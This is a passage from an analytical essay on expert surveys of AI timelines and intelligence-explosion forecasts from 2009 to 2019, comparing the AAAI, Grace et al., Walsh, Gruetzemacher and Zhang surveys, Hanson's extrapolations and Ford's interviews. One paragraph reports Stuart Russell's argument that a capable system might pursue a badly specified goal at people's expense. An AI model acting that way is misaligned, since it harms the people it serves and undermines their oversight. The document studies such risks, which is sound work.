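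Dafoe and Russell were right about the dates, but they passed quickly over the Fellows who answered "never". A quarter of the Fellows chose that answer for superintelligence, whereas only about 4% of respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey chose it for a 50% chance of HLMI. These are different events, and someone can expect machines to match typical workers but never to surpass the best human minds in wisdom and social skills. Still, this is the poll's most useful finding, because it suggests that a sizeable group of senior researchers rejected the idea that superintelligence would ever arrive, not only that it would arrive soon. Dafoe and Russell joked that Etzioni's headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, but that would also have been wrong, because people can expect something without thinking it must happen.

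They also argued that if experts should ignore any catastrophe more than 25 years away, they should ignore climate change. The analogy works only if early research on AI safety is useful, as early cuts in emissions are. One argument that it is came from the Asilomar conference, where several researchers hoped to build systems that are uncertain about what people want, and so have a reason to let people switch them off. According to Slate Star Codex, the technical participants thought this feasible but expected it to require rebuilding reinforcement learning, the method of training systems by reward, from the ground up. Such work could take decades, which is a reason to start early. But the dispute was also partly about priorities, which forecasts can't settle. A critic like Weld could accept the argument for starting early and still think that the same researchers would do more good by working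 on unemployment or terrorism.

In an answer printed below the reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He welcomed what he saw as agreement that scientists should judge the risk from data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. On the remaining differences, he wrote that "time will tell". He defended his poll as "unique data", but did not respond to the point that Russell had ticked "more than 25 years" and was worried anyway.

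### What a joint statement can show

At least four people who wrote the Stanford report, Etzioni, Erik Brynjolfsson, David Parkes and Kevin Leyton-Brown, had also signed the 2015 open letter. They had not necessarily changed their minds, since a person can want more research on safe AI and also think superhuman robots are probably impossible. But a historian who had only one of the documents might count these four as worried, based on the letter, or as dismissive, based on the report.

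A statement that many people sign can contain only what all of them accept. The Asilomar organisers made this explicit by requiring 90% support for each principle, so a claim that 70% of participants supported, such as a date or a view on takeoff, could not have made the list. The level of support for each rejected version would show more about where participants disagreed than the 23 principles do.

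AAAI wrote to 193 Fellows and 113 did not reply, so readers can at least judge how far the missing answers might change the poll's result. The open letter has no response rate, because nobody knows how many researchers never saw it or saw it and decided not to sign. Many signatories were not researchers. At one count, the Future of Life Institute listed 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people as signatories of the Asilomar principles.

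The 90% at Asilomar is a share of a known group, but an organisation concerned about AI risk had invited its members. Some held grants for AI safety research, and the organisers had arranged a two-day workshop for them. Attendees could still have been sincere, but people who doubted the value of the subject were less likely to be there. The Stanford panel had the opposite bias if its organisers looked for experts on the near-term uses of AI.

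Joint statements are better evidence of what researchers feel able to endorse in public than of what they think is likely. In 2009, the AAAI panel's subgroup wanted to reassure people that radical outcomes were unlikely. In 2017, at least 90% of the participants at a conference with many leading AI researchers supported strict controls on recursively self-improving systems. Some of that change came from who attended, but Selman, Ng and Margaret Boden were at both meetings. The meetings did not establish whether researchers outside them thought an explosion likely, a question Grace and her colleagues put to more than 1,600 researchers in 2016.

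## 2016: what machine-learning researchers said, and how wording changed it

In May and June 2016, Grace and her colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive and what would happen afterwards. The median respondent gave a dramatic technological speed-up a 20% chance within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within thirty.

Grace and colleagues randomly gave researchers different versions of the question about arrival dates. Those asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving typically chose one 40 years away. Those asked the same about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, typically chose one 90 years away, although the two descriptions cover almost the same event. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the four groups' 50% dates had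 differed by at most ten years.

### Who answered

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied (21%). People publish there whether or not they care about superintelligence, so the list avoided much of the self-selection in the polls at AGI meetings. A commentator on Slate Star Codex Abridged (2017) thought Müller and Bostrom's survey had drawn heavily on "weird futurist conferences" and welcomed one that did not. However, the new list covered only machine learning, not the whole of AI.

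Unlike Müller and Bostrom, Grace and colleagues left the survey's content and aims out of their invitation. They also paid people to take part. The questionnaire's opening page, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, described only "a study of progress in artificial intelligence" that would take about 12 minutes. The team developed the questions by interviewing machine-learning researchers. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey and its later rounds, Grace explains that they also had test respondents talk through what they thought each question meant.

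Enthusiasts don't seem to have dominated the replies. Only 8% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and a third had thought about it a little or very little. The average respondent at the 2011 Oxford conference, however, had reported an interest close to sustained study. The drawback is that many of the 2016 respondents probably worked out their answers on the spot.

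To keep the form short, Grace and colleagues gave each person a random selection of the questions. About 260 people answered the question about the date of HLMI, 97 answered the one about full automation, and about 60 or 70 received each question about the causes of AI progress. These low numbers do not mean that other people refused to answer. The team also split the people answering each date question between the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years framings, so each median for full automation comes from only about 50 people.

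The researchers also looked up public information about 406 respondents and a random sample of 399 people who had not replied. (The paper doesn't explain why the first number is higher than 352.) The largest differences were:

| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 92% | 84% |
| Average number of citations | 2,741 | 4,528 |
| Average years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 |

Grace and colleagues called the differences between respondents and non-respondents small, which is a little generous, since the average non-respondent had 65% more citations. However, among those who replied, neither citations nor seniority predicted the HLMI date they gave, so hearing from more senior researchers would probably not have changed that date much. The paper reports no similar check for the intelligence-explosion questions. Comparing careers also can't detect whether respondents and non-respondents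 with similar careers held different opinions, and Hubert Dreyfus's refusal in the earlier survey had raised concern about that kind of non-response bias.

### A higher bar for HLMI

Müller and Bostrom's HLMI only had to match a typical human in most professions, whereas the 2016 version had to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The instructions were to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A machine that could replace every dentist would therefore count even if patients refused to use it.

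Grace chose a more demanding definition partly because she feared that respondents to earlier surveys had pictured a relatively low level of performance, as she explained in a post for AI Impacts. A machine that did average work in 60% of professions would meet the old definition but fall far short of the new one. The new definition should therefore produce later dates, and the dates were later. With the framing used in earlier surveys, the median 50% date was 40 years away, or about 2056, compared with 2035 to 2050 in those surveys. Grace still found the later dates surprising, given several years of fast progress in machine learning. Because the respondents had changed along with the definition, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from each.

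The aggregate forecast, which combines both framings, gave HLMI a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45, or by 2061. The typical respondent thought HLMI was less likely to come within 9 years. According to AI Impacts, the median respondent in the fixed-years framing gave HLMI a 1% chance within 10 years, and the median respondent in the other framing put the 10% date 15 years away. A minority who thought HLMI might come very soon pulled up the average.

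### Every task or every occupation

The people who were asked about full automation first estimated when machines would be able to take over four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable and estimated when that would happen. Finally, they gave a date for full automation, when "all occupations are fully automatable". As with HLMI, machines had to do the work better and more cheaply, and respondents were told to ignore adoption.

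AI Impacts published the median answers. Half the respondents answered in the form shown in the second column of this table, and the other half in the form shown in the last two:

| | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% | 10% |
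| An occupation among the last | 100 | 0% | 3.5% |
| Full automation of labour | 90 | 0.01% | 3% |
| HLMI | 40 | 10% | 30% (within 40 years) |

Machines that can do every task can do all the tasks in every job, so full automation cannot come later than HLMI. Yet respondents put it 50 years later. In the fixed-years framing, they thought HLMI a thousand times as likely as full automation within 20 years. The aggregate forecasts were 45 years for HLMI and 122 for full automation. (The 2018 journal version of the paper gives the median for full automation as 100 years instead of 90, which only widens the gap.)

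Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Had they seen both, many would presumably have noticed the problem and moved one of the dates. But some people seem to have been inconsistent within the questions about jobs. The median date for an occupation among the last to be automated was 100 years away, while the median for all occupations was 90. If the same people answered both questions, at least a few of them expected machines to master every job before they mastered one of them.

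When the same gap appeared in later rounds of the survey, Grace and colleagues wrote that they did not know the cause, but suggested several:

- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". People who answered about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disasters.
- Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
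- Despite the instructions, "full automation of labour" may have made them think of machines actually replacing everyone, which would take longer than making it possible.
- Thinking through particular jobs may have changed people's expectations.

The table gives some reason to prefer the last of these explanations. Disruption could explain the whole gap only if respondents put the chance of a disaster that stops AI progress at around 90%, which is roughly what it takes to cut 30% to 3%. But they also gave surgeons a 50% chance of becoming replaceable within 50 years, on a question that didn't tell them to ignore disasters. Physical work can't be the main reason either, because AI researchers mostly work at computers and respondents still gave their job a later date than HLMI. Thinking about adoption may have led respondents to give a later date for full automation, but it is harder to see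 why it would delay the date for AI researchers so much.

People can easily imagine a machine that does "every task" without picturing any of the tasks. If they have to imagine a machine running a research group, choosing experiments and noticing when a result looks wrong, they are more likely to think of things that current systems can't do. The later dates aren't necessarily more accurate, because people may also overestimate how hard a job is when they know it well, and everyone who took the survey knew AI research well. In the 2023 round, respondents who named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated most often chose one in computing and mathematics.

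### The job of AI researcher

The date when machines can do AI research matters more for an intelligence explosion than the date when they can drive trucks or perform surgery, because recursive self-improvement depends on it. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents put the 50% date for automating AI research ten years after HLMI. In the fixed-years framing, respondents gave it a 10% chance within 50 years, although other respondents had given HLMI a 30% chance within 40.

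The gap is wider in the aggregate forecasts. For respondents who had studied in Asia, the forecast was 30 years until HLMI and 109 years until the automation of AI research. For those who had studied in North America, it was 74 and 124 years.

Respondents probably imagined different things when they read "HLMI" and "AI researcher", which would make both dates unreliable. Taken literally, these answers mean that machines would do everything better than people for a decade or more while people still did the AI research, and hardly anyone can have believed that. A forecaster who wanted to know when an intelligence explosion could start would have had to choose between about 2056 and 2066 using the medians, or between dates many decades apart using the aggregate forecasts.

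Questions about an occupation tended to produce later dates than questions about a task, and the published timeline showed both on one chart. The aggregate forecast for proving publishable theorems, a task, was 43 years, much sooner than the forecast for AI researcher, an occupation. AI Impacts warned that this did not mean respondents thought AI research was harder than mathematics. A question about a "math researcher" would probably have produced a later date than one about "math research".

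The 2018 journal version is the better source for figures on individual jobs. Grace and colleagues appear to have mislabelled three rows of the regional breakdown in their first preprint. According to that version, people who had studied in Europe expected machines to replace surgeons in about 19 years and truck drivers in about 46. In the journal version, the figures are 46 years for surgeons, 13 for truck drivers and 19 for retail salespeople. These fit the overall medians and the dates in the abstract, which are the same in both versions. The row for AI researchers did not change.

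### Naming a year or naming a probability

The median respondent thought HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years in the fixed-probabilities framing, but a 30% chance over the same period in the fixed-years framing. The two answers can be compared directly because of a typing error. Grace and colleagues had meant to ask about 50 years, as they did for the occupations, but wrote 40, which happened to match the median answer from the other half of the sample.

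The gap between the two framings was largest for distant events. Respondents who named years put a 50% chance of automating truck drivers' work 10 years away, and those who named probabilities agreed, giving a median of 50% at 10 years. For surgeons, the 50% point was 30 years away in one framing and 50 in the other. For AI researchers' own work, it was 50 years away when respondents named a year, but those who named a probability gave only a 10% chance by then.

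The type of answer requested may have contributed to this. Respondents asked for the year with a 50% chance had to name one, and 50 or 100 years from now are convenient round numbers. Those asked for the probability 20 years from now could put 0% if they had no idea how anyone would build such a machine. This is only a guess, but it would explain why answers to the two forms were closest for truck drivers, since driverless vehicles were already on the roads and respondents had something to base an answer on.

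The wording affected the researchers' answers despite their training in statistics. Before the survey, AI Impacts had tried most of these questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and had usually found the same pattern. The effect appeared again in the 2023 round of the survey, where Grace and colleagues found that the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities framing and 34 in the fixed-years framing.

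The earlier surveys with comparable dates all used the fixed-probabilities framing, and their dates would probably have been later if respondents had assigned probabilities to given years instead. The statistical model in the 2018 paper, which adjusts for respondents' region, gender, citations and seniority, implies that the fixed-probabilities framing brought the 50% date for HLMI about 30% closer. Removing that effect from Müller and Bostrom's date of 2040, which was about 27 years away at the time, would move it to around 2051. But the two surveys had different respondents and definitions, so the adjustment is very rough.

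Hanson thought such results were a reason to distrust the dates altogether. According to AI Impacts' summary of his views, people shouldn't believe AI researchers who give 50-year timescales, because rephrasing the question, for instance by asking when most people will lose their jobs, produces different timescales. Grace took a milder view in the FAQ, calling the forecasts rough estimates that should prompt closer study. The survey results support Hanson's distrust of the exact years. They do less to weaken the claim that researchers thought HLMI possible this century, since even the cautious fixed-years answers gave it a 30% chance within 40 years. But the answers about full automation weaken even that claim.

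### Hanson's outside view

Hanson preferred to estimate when human-level AI would arrive by asking researchers how far their own area had come and extending the past rate of progress, rather than asking them to predict anything. Grace and colleagues included this method as a third way to estimate the date.

Hanson described the method in a 2012 blog post, *AI Progress Estimate*. He had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993 and had just returned to a conference on probability in AI after many years away. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated about 27% of its sentences as true and 8% as describing something important in the video. Hanson guessed that his area had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, and that progress had not noticeably sped up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly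 agreed.

If an area covers 5% of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 400 years, of which 380 remain. At 10%, 180 years remain. Hanson concluded that, if progress continued at the same rate, people probably had "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries".

Over the next five years, he put the question to about a dozen more experts, mostly at conferences and private meetings, and added their answers to the post. They included:

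- 5% for analogical reasoning, from Melanie Mitchell
- 10% for knowledge representation, from Murray Shanahan
- 20% for language processing, from Claire Cardie, though Henry Kautz later said 10%, with faster progress in the last five years
- less than 1% for robots grasping objects, from Aaron Dollar, who did see progress speeding up
- already past human level twenty years earlier for constraint satisfaction, in which a program finds a solution that meets a set of conditions, from Boi Faltings.

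Hanson wanted experts to judge each area as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier. Otherwise they could redefine it around whatever had worked, and progress would look faster than it was. The precaution was sensible, but he chose the experts informally, often because he happened to meet them.

In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human-level ability it had covered since they started. Someone who had worked in speech recognition for 6 years and thought it had come 15% of the way would imply a total of 40 years, with 34 to go. The two surveys gave very different results, which AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* converted to years from 2020:

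| Respondents | Number | Median years from 2020 to human-level ability |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, all usable answers | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in their area | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

The overall result of 36 years, counted from 2020, gives 2056, the same year as the median answer when people estimated the date of HLMI directly. This match depends on how many newcomers were in the sample. If more of the respondents had been senior, the extrapolated date would have been much later, but the direct estimates would have stayed about the same because they hardly varied with seniority.

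Hanson had questioned only people with at least twenty years' experience, which explains part of the difference. His list also included areas such as analogical reasoning that did not appear among the machine-learning researchers' answers. Even so, answers from the eight researchers with that much experience in the 2016 survey implied a wait less than half as long as his experts' answers did.

A researcher who had entered the field in 2011 had seen little except the rise of deep learning, while one who had entered in 1991 averaged those years with two slower decades. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and only 10% said it had been faster in the first half. If the acceleration continued, even the newcomers' extrapolations would underestimate future progress, but the veterans' longer experience would be the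 better guide if it was temporary. The outside view alone can't settle which, because it requires choosing how much of the past to use.

The calculation also assumes, without strong reason, that human-level AI arrives when the middle area on the list reaches human level. Some of the areas are methods, such as reinforcement learning, and engineers might build human-level AI with a few of them even if the others make no progress. Hanson's method can't test whether recursive self-improvement will happen, because its constant rate of progress assumes that AI systems won't speed up research before human-level AI arrives.

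### The three questions about an intelligence explosion

After the questions about dates, Grace and colleagues turned to what would follow. For the first two of these questions, respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point:

- On technological speed-up, they gave the chance that "the rate of global technological improvement will dramatically increase", for example by a factor of ten, "as a result of machine intelligence". The medians were 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty.
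- On superintelligence, they gave the chance of machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", which the form explained as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". The medians were 10% within two years and 50% within thirty.
- On the argument itself, they read that "if AI systems do nearly all research and development", improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, "including further progress in AI". In less than five years, this loop "could cause" technology to advance more than ten times faster. They then said how likely it was that the argument was "broadly correct".

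The answers about the argument were:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

The paper summarizes researchers' view of explosive progress after HLMI as "possible but improbable". That summary is based on the two-year answers and describes them fairly, but it fits the answers about the argument less well, because half the respondents chose "about even" or higher. Overall opinion is better described as divided and somewhat doubtful, with 29% finding the argument likely and 50% finding it unlikely.

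Respondents also disagreed widely about the chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI. A quarter put it at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

The median probability of superintelligence within two years of HLMI was the same as in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The median for thirty years was 50%, compared with 75% in their full sample and 50% among the most cited researchers they surveyed. This fits the suspicion that the AGI group had raised the earlier median and that mainstream researchers' views had stayed roughly the same. However, the two surveys defined both HLMI and superintelligence differently.

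The 50% is also oddly low, given that vastly cheaper machines counted too. According to another question on the form, the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 8,000 in thirty. A machine that was already cheaper than a human worker when HLMI arrived would cost a tiny fraction of a human wage thirty years later, even if it became no more intelligent. Respondents may have expected hardware progress to slow down, or have thought of robots, whose motors and joints do not get cheaper the way computer chips do. But many of them probably ignored the part about cost and answered about capability.

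The high bar for HLMI also makes answers to the speed-up question hard to interpret. HLMI must beat people at every task, but machines might beat them at AI research years before they can, say, repair a roof. An intelligence explosion could therefore start, and perhaps finish, before HLMI arrives. Someone who expected this could give a low chance of a further tenfold speed-up in the two years after HLMI and be mistaken for a sceptic. The question about the argument avoids this problem because it starts from AI doing nearly all research and development.

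The word "could" is a weakness in that question. A respondent might call the argument correct because a feedback loop could make progress ten times faster, yet think it probably won't. Another might take "broadly correct" to mean that the speed-up will happen. The share who thought the argument was likely to be correct is therefore not quite the same as the share who expected an intelligence explosion.

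Grace and colleagues randomly varied the wording of the questions about dates but not of these three, so the survey gives no estimate of how much wording affected the answers about an explosion. It probably had some effect, given the results for full automation. For example, respondents might have given a tenfold speed-up a lower probability if they had first considered how it would affect drug trials, power stations and house building, just as thinking about particular jobs seems to have led respondents to give later dates for full automation.

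Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents to name the most important misunderstandings behind public concern about AI, and 74 people described one or more. Only five mentioned the expectation of sudden or surprising events. Many more complained that people overestimated current AI or underestimated how far away AGI was. For these researchers, as for the AAAI panel in 2009, the usual objection seems to have been about when AGI would arrive, not about takeoff.

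The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example, and a 20% chance that it would be extremely good. Respondents also read a short argument by Stuart Russell that a highly capable system might pursue a badly specified goal at people's expense. Seventy percent called this at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought it less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI, and someone who expected HLMI to take several decades could hold both views.

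### How much faster would more researchers make progress?

The survey also included questions about what drives AI progress, though hardly anyone has used them to study takeoff. Respondents imagined that the previous decade had gone differently, and estimated how much less progress there would have been. Each person received three of these five questions:

| Imagined change over the decade | Median loss of progress | Answers |
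|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 71 |
| Hardware costs fall by a factor of 5, not 20 | 50% | 64 |
| Half as much effort on training data | 40% | 71 |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 68 |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 59 |

The answer about researcher effort allows a rough calculation of how many artificial researchers an explosion would need. Neither the respondents nor Grace and colleagues made this calculation, so it is an inference from their answers. Suppose that the rate of progress is proportional to researcher effort raised to some power *a*. If half the effort gives 70% of the progress, then:

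0.5^a = 0.7, so a = ln 0.7 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.51

Progress then grows roughly as the square root of effort. Making it ten times faster through effort alone would take 10^(1/*a*) times as much effort, where *a* is about 0.51. With the unrounded value of *a*, that is about 88 times as much, so a field with 1,000 researchers would need the equivalent of nearly 88,000.

That would take decades of training and hiring with human researchers, but with AI systems that can do the same work it would mean running enough copies, so the answer doesn't rule out an explosion. It suggests, however, that replacing each human researcher with one equally good machine would have no dramatic effect, and that even ten machines per person would speed up progress only about threefold.

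The calculation is very sensitive to the survey answer. If halving the effort reduced progress by only 20%, a tenfold speed-up would need about 1,300 times the effort, but if it reduced progress by 50%, ten times the effort would be enough. The form may have influenced the answers, because it gave 50% and 20% as example answers and the median fell between them. When Grace and colleagues repeated the questions in 2023, they got so many answers of 0% and 100% that they suspected some respondents had misunderstood. Respondents also considered only a halving of effort, so applying their answers to an 88-fold increase extrapolates far beyond what they were asked.

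The form described the missing researchers as "of the same quality", so the answers don't address Yudkowsky's argument that no number of chimpanzees could do the work of one human scientist. The answer about algorithms is closer to his point. Respondents thought that half as many new ideas would have meant half as much progress, so by the same reasoning ten times as many ideas would make progress ten times faster. The difficulty would then be producing the ideas, and the survey had no question about how many more of them a cleverer researcher would have.

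The answer about hardware suggests the opposite. Respondents thought that slower falls in the cost of computing would have reduced progress as much as a shortage of ideas would have. Artificial researchers could not make chips cheaper quickly, and during a takeoff they and their experiments would have to share the existing chips. The 88-fold figure is based on the assumption that extra researchers remain as useful when each has less hardware, so the true number could be much higher.

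The result can also be put into the simple equation for takeoff, dI/dt = k·I^p, if AI does all the research and its effective effort rises in line with its ability. If respondents thought of progress as equal additions to ability, p is about 0.5 and the percentage growth rate keeps falling, so there is no explosion. If they thought of it as equal percentage gains, which is how engineers usually describe improvements in computing, p is about 1.5. Starting from the same growth of 10% a year, ability would in theory become infinite in year 20. The median of 30% is compatible with both outcomes because the questionnaire told respondents to judge progress "as you naturally conceive of it".

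## 2017–2019: the last surveys of the decade and whether opinion had moved

From 2017 to 2019, researchers asked published AI researchers, roboticists, conference attendees and some of the field's best-known figures when machines would match people. The main surveys of AI researchers gave a 50% date for HLMI of around 2060, some twenty years later than the 2040 date in Müller and Bostrom's survey. None of this work gave a probability for a fast takeoff, so the 2016 answers were the decade's last on that subject.

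### AI authors, roboticists and readers of a news site

The AI researcher Toby Walsh suspected that AGI enthusiasts had skewed Müller and Bostrom's results toward dates that were too early, so he surveyed other people using the same definition of HLMI, a machine that can do most professions at least as well as a typical human. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports his results.

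Early in 2017 Walsh collected answers from 200 authors at two general AI conferences, 101 robotics researchers and 548 readers of The Conversation, a news site written by academics. The readers had followed a link from an article about a program that had just beaten top poker players. The medians were:

| Group | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance | Occupations at risk within two decades, out of 70 |
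|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 | 33 |
| Robotics researchers | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 | 29 |
| Readers | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 | 37 |

Walsh had thought that advances in deep learning since 2013 might lead to earlier dates, but both expert groups gave 50% dates more than twenty years later than the 2040 given by Müller and Bostrom's respondents. The readers' answer was close to 2040. They are a poor guide to the general public, though, because people who volunteer for a survey on automation after reading an article about a machine winning at poker probably find the subject more pressing than most people do.

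Everyone judged the 70 occupations before giving a date for HLMI. Thinking about particular jobs seems to have led to later dates in the 2016 survey and may have done so here. But the readers went through the same list and still answered 2039.

The dates are also approximate, because respondents picked from eight options (2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, after 2100 and never) and Walsh estimated the medians by interpolating between them. The middle answer of both expert groups fell between 2050 and 2075, so the four-year gap between their medians means little. The experts' 90% dates fall after 2100, the last year listed, so they must depend on an assumption about what "after 2100" meant.

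### How many human tasks, and when

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked about "human tasks", meaning all the tasks that people are currently paid to do, and avoided terms such as HLMI and AGI. In the summer of 2018 they approached random attendees at two mainstream conferences in Stockholm, ICML and IJCAI, and at a conference on human-level AI in Prague (HLAI), which included that year's AGI meeting. Of the 406 people who gave an email address, 164 completed the survey.

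The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of human tasks and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Individual answers covered almost the whole range from 0% to 100%, even for what AI could do in 2018, perhaps because respondents had no list of tasks to count.

They then estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that AI could do a given share of tasks at least as well as a typical human:

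| Share of human tasks | Many narrow systems together | One broadly capable system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years | — |
| 90% | 25 years | 32.5 years |
| 99% | 50 years | 50 years |

According to these answers, narrow systems would take as long to go from 90% to 99% of tasks as to reach 90%. Whether a definition says "most", "almost all" or "every" task could therefore change a forecast by decades.

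Which conference respondents attended mattered about as much. After adjusting for occupation, region and gender, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that HLAI attendees gave earlier dates and narrower ranges. Their regression implies that these attendees expected to wait a little under half as long as the others for a single system able to do 99% of tasks. In a separate poll at the same conference, 37% of respondents expected human-level AI within ten years and another 28% within twenty, according to the World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (2018). Ben Goertzel, who had helped run the AGI-09 poll, joked that human-level AI would arrive on December 8, 2026, his sixtieth birthday.

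Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about intermediate milestones rather than takeoff, arguing that experts could forecast these without having to picture AI doing recursive research and development. Two of their questions, about computing power, are still relevant to takeoff. Just over half the respondents thought that AI progress would be at least twice as fast if every researcher had unlimited computing power. Nearly half expected a smaller gain, so they must have thought that something other than hardware, such as a shortage of ideas, was holding the field back.

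In the other question, respondents saw a chart on which the computing power used to train leading AI systems doubled every 3.5 months. Their combined forecast was a better than 75% chance that this trend would last ten more years, which would mean 34 doublings, or a roughly 20-billion-fold increase. Even if hardware became 20 times cheaper over the decade, a training run that cost $1 million in 2018 would cost about $1 quadrillion in 2028, around ten times the world's annual economic output. Few respondents can have done this calculation. Quick answers about an intelligence explosion, which also involves compounding growth, may be no more carefully worked out.

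### Eighteen guesses from famous researchers

The futurist Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent people in AI for *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis. He asked each to name the year by which there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI. Five declined, and most of the others answered anonymously. The 18 guesses have a mean of 2099 and a median of 2093.

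Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the two people willing to be named, gave the earliest and latest guesses, 2029 and 2200. In Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018), Brooks called Kurzweil's date "nonsense" and expected machines to be only as smart as a mouse by 2029. Eight of the 18 guesses were exactly 50, 100 or 150 years away, which suggests that many interviewees were giving rough estimates. Stuart Russell told Ford that a numerical prediction felt "quite futile", because nobody can schedule the breakthroughs that human-level AI needs.

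Ford said most other surveys had produced dates between 2040 and 2050. But mainstream researchers' usual answer had already moved into the 2060s in the 2016 survey and Walsh's, so the median for Ford's group was about thirty years later than theirs, not fifty. He suggested to The Verge that age partly explained his group's later dates, since several interviewees were in their seventies and had lived through the field's disappointments. The veterans Hanson polled were similarly cautious. In the 2016 survey, however, seniority did not predict respondents' HLMI dates, although few of them had worked as long as Ford's interviewees.

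Ford discussed the risks of AI with all the interviewees and asked at least one, the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, about the "fast take-off scenario", but he did not ask for its probability.

### The 2019 survey

Baobao Zhang, who had worked on the 2016 survey, repeated parts of it with several colleagues in autumn 2019. They published the results in 2022 in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They wrote to all 2,652 authors at the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), the same two conferences as before. About 20% replied, and 289 gave usable answers about HLMI.

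For these new respondents, HLMI now stood for "human-level machine intelligence". It would exist when machines could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is easier to reach than the 2016 standard of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060.

Zhang and colleagues also combined the answers differently. They took the median of each of the two numbers that define a curve's shape and built one curve from those medians, instead of averaging everyone's curves. Applied to the 2016 data, this method gives 2058 instead of 2061. By this measure, machine-learning researchers put HLMI 42 years away in 2016, and a new sample put an easier version of it 41 years away in 2019.

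The team also wrote to the 352 people who had answered in 2016. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match the old and new answers about HLMI for 49 of them. These 49 saw the original definition, in the same framing as before. Their combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, so the expected wait grew from 46 years to 57.

Both samples also answered the question about long-run outcomes for humanity. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in 2016, and 11% of respondents were certain that the outcome would be good or extremely good. But the published questionnaire includes none of the 2016 questions about an intelligence explosion. Asking the repeat respondents those questions again would have been the only chance that decade to find out whether individuals had changed their minds about takeoff.

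### The decade's answers side by side

The table below covers the surveys and polls from 2009 to 2019. It includes Alexander Kruel's interviews from 2011–2012, which AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) summarises. About half of his interviewees worked on AGI. The last column gives the median chance of superintelligence within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI, and a dash means there is no group figure.

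| Year | Who answered | What machines must be able to do | 50% date | Years ahead | Superintelligence within 2 / 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21 people at AGI-09 | Pass a Turing test | 2040 | 31 | — |
| 2011 | 35 people at an Oxford conference | Replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 | 39 | — |
| 2011 | 60 people at an AGI conference | Artificial general intelligence | Nearly half said before 2030 | — | — |
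| 2011–12 | 37 people Kruel interviewed | Roughly match people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2035 | 23 | — |
| 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | Do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 | 27 | 10% / 75% |
| 2013 | 29 of the most cited AI researchers (part of the 170) | Same | 2050 | 37 | 5% / 50% |
| 2012–17 | About 15 veterans Hanson polled | Reach human level in the expert's own area | About 2392, by extrapolation | 372, from 2020 | — |
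| 2016 | 80 AAAI Fellows | Superintelligence | 92.5% said after 2041 or never | Over 25 | — |
| 2016 | About 260 machine-learning authors | Do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 | 10% / 50% |
| 2016 | 97 authors in the same survey | Do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2138 | 122 | Same survey |
| 2017 | 200 AI authors | Do most professions as well as a typical human | 2061 | 44 | — |
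| 2017 | 101 robotics researchers | Same | 2065 | 48 | — |
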